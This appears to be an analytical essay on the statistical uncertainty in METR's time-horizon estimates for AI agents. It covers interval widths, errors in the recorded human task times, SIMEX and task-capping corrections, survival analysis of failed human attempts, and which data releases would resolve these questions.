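Claude Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 is borderline. The data can't establish which of the two strongest agents has the longer horizon, even if the correlation were 0.9.

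By the same calculation, if two agents each have an interval from half to twice its estimated horizon, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, one horizon must be roughly 1.7 times the other before the difference is clear. If both intervals are as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, the ratio must be about 2.7.

By either standard, METR's data are not enough to rank Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their horizons range from 4.9 to 6.4 hours, a ratio of only 1.3.

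Comparisons across suite versions need a wider margin because the tasks have changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 TH1 agents when it introduced TH1.1, so some older agents have no directly comparable figure. The gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 is large enough to remain despite the change. The upper limit of Opus 4.1's interval on TH1 was 3.3 hours. Even if the new suite raised that limit by 56 percent, as much as it raised GPT-5's estimate, it would be 5.1 hours, just below Opus 4.6's lower limit of 5.3 hours.

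## Errors in the human times that the intervals leave out

METR's bootstrap resamples families, tasks and runs, but each task keeps the same human time. If METR recorded a six-hour task as taking 20 hours, every resample that includes the task has the same error.

Leaving out these errors affects the width of the intervals less than one might expect. Each task keeps the same error whenever it is drawn, so resampling the tasks already reproduces most of the scatter that independent errors cause. But resampling can't reveal errors that push the horizon in one direction, and even purely random errors in the human times do this to the horizons of the strongest agents.

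### How large the errors are

In the March 2026 review for METR, Barry measured the errors in human attempts. He assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the spread of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. About 80 percent of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. For averages of three successful attempts, 80 percent should fall within a factor of 1.8.

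Barry checked expert estimates using tasks that were estimated first and then completed successfully by at least one person. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the measured time. An expert's estimate is therefore less accurate than timing one person doing the task.

The estimates METR uses may be less accurate than this, because Barry could check only tasks that someone had completed, while METR relies on estimates where it has no successful attempt. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry recalled hearing that only 60 percent of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average human time. The fourfold figure implies about 70 percent, though noise in the human averages could explain the difference.

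The human times for short tasks also include overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that overhead varies for reasons unrelated to difficulty, it could contribute to the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

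### What random errors do to the fit

Suppose a suite has eight tasks at each of five true lengths: 3.75 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Suppose also that METR records half of the tasks at their true length, a quarter at four times their true length and a quarter at a quarter of their true length. These errors are about as large as those in expert estimates. The next table shows how they affect the results for an agent with a true horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1.

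| Length | Success on tasks that truly have this length | Tasks recorded at this length | Success on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 8 | 85% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 8 | 64% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 6 | 44% |
| 64 hours | 11% | 2 | 33% |

At 4 hours, the errors nearly cancel. The eight tasks recorded as 4 hours include two that really take 1 hour and two that really take 16. The six tasks recorded as 16 hours include two that really take 4, but the suite has no tasks that really take 64 hours and that METR could have recorded as 16. The two tasks recorded as 64 hours both really take 16. The agent therefore seems to do much better on very long tasks than it really does.

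A little algebra gives the general rule. Let t be a task's true time, x its recorded time, and u a random error that is unrelated to t:

log x = log t + u

Let m be the geometric mean length of the tasks in the suite. Let r be the share of the variance in recorded log times that comes from real differences in length, with the rest coming from errors. If the true log times and the errors both follow bell curves, the average true log time of tasks recorded at x is

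log m + r(log x − log m).

A task recorded as much longer than m is, on average, closer to m than its recorded time suggests. Putting this average in place of log t in METR's formula for the log-odds gives

β[log h − log m − r(log x − log m)].

The slope with respect to log x is now rβ, which is shallower than β because r is less than 1. The log-odds are zero, and the fitted horizon therefore lies, at

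x = m × (h/m)^(1/r).

If an agent's true horizon h equals m, its fitted horizon is correct. The fitted horizon is too short when h is below m and too long when h is above m, and in the latter case the error grows with the distance between them. The spread of true times around their average flattens the curve a little more but doesn't move its midpoint.

The size of the effect can be roughly estimated for TH1.1. If its tasks of a minute or more are evenly spread on a log scale up to 30 hours, m is about 42 minutes. With Barry's error sizes and three successful attempts per timed task, r is about 0.88. A fitted horizon of 12 hours then corresponds to a true horizon of 8.4 hours, which is 30 percent shorter. For a fitted horizon of 59 minutes, the true horizon is only 4 percent shorter.

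The bell-curve assumption spreads the effect too widely, because METR's tasks are distributed fairly evenly over the logarithmic scale. In an even suite, as in the table, most of the distortion comes from the longest tasks. These also have the least reliable times in TH1.1, since nearly all the tasks above 8 hours have only estimated times.

### Why unequal difficulty is different

Real differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also flatten the curve, but they don't move its midpoint. The next table compares the two cases in the five-length suite. In the last row, METR records every time correctly, but a quarter of the tasks at each length are as easy for the agent as tasks one-fourth as long, and another quarter are as hard as tasks four times as long.

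| True horizon on ordinary tasks | What varies | Fitted slope | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | nothing | 1.00 | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | errors in the human times | 0.77 | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| 8 hours | nothing | 1.00 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 hours | errors in the human times | 0.71 | 11.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 8 hours | difficulty at each length | 0.87 | 8 hours | 1.6 hours |

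Both horizons in the second-to-last row are wrong. The last row needs almost no correction, because the agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length does fall to 50 percent at 8 hours and to 80 percent at about 1.5 hours.

At every recorded length, some tasks are harder than their length suggests and others are easier, and the two balance out. Errors in the recorded times put some above the true time and others below it, but these don't balance out at every recorded length, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number of overestimates.

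Expert estimates could have either kind of error. Experts who are unsure about a task may give a figure close to that of similar tasks, so that the true time is equally likely to fall above or below any given estimate. Statisticians call this Berkson error. It flattens the curve, as unequal difficulty does, but doesn't lengthen the horizons of strong agents. Barry's analysis assumes the other kind of error for all tasks, so the corrections below are too large if the experts' errors are Berkson errors.

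### Adding noise to find out what noise does

Nobody can remove the errors from METR's human times, but anyone can add more. Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which works as follows:

1. Estimate how large the existing errors are. Barry used the spreads described above and treated the SWAA times as exact.
2. Multiply each task's human time by an extra random factor. At noise level 1, the extra errors have the same variance as the existing ones. Barry made 200 altered datasets at each level.
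3. Fit the agent's success curve to every altered dataset and record the horizons.
4. Fit a trend to the horizons as the noise level rises.
5. Extend the trend backwards to a noise level of −1, where the added noise would exactly cancel the existing errors.

Barry assumed that each unit of noise multiplies the horizon by a constant. The algebra above supports this assumption, because 1/r increases linearly with the variance of the errors, and the logarithm of the fitted horizon increases with it.

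For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard fit gives a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and SIMEX lowers this to 7 hours 38 minutes. These figures imply that each unit of added noise multiplied the horizon by about 1.57, so removing one unit divides it by the same factor.

| Curve | 50% horizon after SIMEX | Change | 80% horizon after SIMEX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
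| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |

The shared slope changes least because it depends on all the agents, so misplaced long tasks can't flatten Claude Opus 4.6's curve separately from the others. The correction narrows the range of the four 50% horizons from 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from how sensitive each one is to errors in the human times, which is another reason to prefer the shared slope for recent agents.

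On the private tasks alone, the four corrected horizons range from 5.15 to 5.6 hours. They are close to the lower limit of METR's published interval, 5.3 hours, and two are slightly below it.

The SIMEX estimates are very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by between 0 and 150 percent in 95 percent of the altered datasets. Dividing the 12-hour estimate by the same factors, 1 to 2.5, gives a true horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours, so Barry says a reduction of 0 to 60 percent is possible. The method also extrapolates to a noise level that no dataset can have, and any mistake in the assumed size or form of the errors carries over into its results.

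For agents before Claude Opus 4.5, SIMEX hardly changed the 50% horizon. This fits an earlier test by Kwa and colleagues, who multiplied every task's duration by a random factor and found little effect on the forecast date of a one-month horizon. The agents in that test had horizons far from the end of the suite. But Barry found that the 80% horizons were consistently too short, as expected from the flattening of the curve. He suggests raising them by perhaps 20%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 50%.

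### Capping tasks at 8 hours

Barry also tried a cruder check, recording every task above 8 hours as taking exactly 8 hours. Barry considers this cautious because several of these tasks probably do take more than 8 hours. The cap shortened recent agents' 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent and had less effect on older agents and on 80% horizons.

Some of that reduction is automatic, because shortening the recorded times of tasks shortens the horizons fitted to them. Some agents still had horizons above 8 hours, which Barry takes as a sign that a few wildly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons. The check tests that explanation, but it misses smaller errors, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours. It also gives the wrong time to any task that really takes 20 hours. Horizons above the cap are extrapolations, because the capped suite has no tasks that long.

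### People who failed

All of Barry's corrections assume that the human times are right on average. Kwa and colleagues think the times for long tasks may be too short, because METR counts only successful attempts, and on many long tasks fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The people who finish are likely to be the faster ones.

Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 8. METR drops the third and records 2 hours 50 minutes. Survival analysis would treat the failed attempt as evidence that the third person needed more than 8 hours. If individual times vary as much as Barry found, the best estimate of the task's length becomes about 4 hours 40 minutes, 65 percent longer than METR's figure. But if the third person gives up after 20 minutes, the estimate hardly changes, since most people would need more than 20 minutes.

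That second case weakens one of METR's reasons for ignoring failures. METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early on difficult tasks and move on to tasks likely to pay them more. Survival analysis gives such short attempts little weight, but it handles other failures less well. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, so counting their long failed attempts would measure the wrong population. Others may have stopped because they saw the work was going badly, and they would then have needed even longer than the method assumes.

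ErnestScribbler estimated the effect in a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026. Taking failed human attempts into account raised agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The reanalysis also found two other effects:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

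The first effect is modest. If the widening applies on a logarithmic scale, an interval from half to twice the horizon would widen to a factor of 2.2 in each direction. Resampling the tasks may already capture some of that added scatter.

The second effect is much larger because errors shared by all tasks don't average out. If every recorded time is too long by some factor, every horizon is too long by the same factor, while the slopes and the widths of the intervals stay the same. The factor of 2.3 is the error that would result if METR's contractors were all unusually fast or all unusually slow by about one standard deviation, but it isn't evidence that they are. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors.

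Another way to use failed attempts is to fit a success curve to the people. METR's contractors had a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. It finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% trend over the same period.

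The crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, while an agent has a horizon of 4 hours. The curves cross at about 20 hours if the agent's slope is 0.8, but at about 540 hours if it is 0.6. Errors in the human times and a few failures on short tasks can change a slope by that much. Kwa and colleagues also think the human horizon is artificially low, because many of the human failures resulted from the payment scheme.

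### Why the corrections pull in opposite directions

SIMEX lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, while counting failures raises it. The two corrections are compatible because they address different errors, and a suite can have both. SIMEX corrects for random errors in the human times, which put too many overestimated tasks among the suite's longest. Counting failures corrects for a consistent tendency to record timed tasks as shorter than they are.

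If the two effects could be multiplied, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 9.8 to 11.2 hours, not far below the published 12. This is a rough guide because failures should mainly affect tasks that METR timed, while the largest random errors are in tasks whose times it estimated. For older agents, there is little random error to correct, so the net effect would lengthen their horizons.

The human times also depend on the averaging method. According to Kwa, using the arithmetic mean of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25 percent. Barry's estimate of the spread between people predicts nearly the same increase for three or four attempts per task. Choosing a mean is more a matter of definition than an error. The geometric mean is close to the time a typical successful person needs, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts agents'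 success better. The arithmetic mean is more relevant to an employer who wants the total hours a large batch of such tasks would take.

The people who set RE-Bench's passing thresholds could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than eight hours of unaided work would produce. Passing would then take more ability than METR's 8-hour label implies.

None of these corrections changes the growth trend much. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend more. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and those who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 15-minute ones. The people who did the 15-minute tasks would then need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. An agent that progressed from 15-minute to 16-hour tasks would have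 achieved seven doublings instead of six, so the true doubling time would be 14 percent shorter than the measured one.

Kwa expects such errors to have little effect on the long-run trend because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. However, Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, pointed out that a shared error in the estimates for the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

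### The data that would settle it

METR's public data give one human time per task and a label indicating whether people produced it or an expert estimated it. Moss and ErnestScribbler both need more detail. The most useful release would list every human attempt, including failures, with its duration, outcome and an anonymous code for the person. Analysts could then apply survival analysis to the failures. They could also compare the same people across short and long tasks to see whether stronger people worked on the harder ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test this.

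A list of the tasks with both an expert estimate and human times would show which kind of error the experts make. If the human times are centred on the estimate at every length, the errors are Berkson errors and SIMEX overcorrects. If people tend to finish tasks with high estimates faster than the experts predicted, and tasks with low estimates more slowly, a correction like Barry's is appropriate.

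Existing records can't replace timings for the longest tasks. About 26 of the TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more have only an estimated human time. One successful attempt at each would take roughly 400 hours and be enough to detect a shared error larger than a factor of about 1.7. Three successes at each would make the individual times reasonably accurate but would take about 1,200 hours, or about twice that if half the attempts failed after a similar effort. The human attempts in the original paper took 2,529 hours in total. The far longer tasks in TH2 would take even longer to time.
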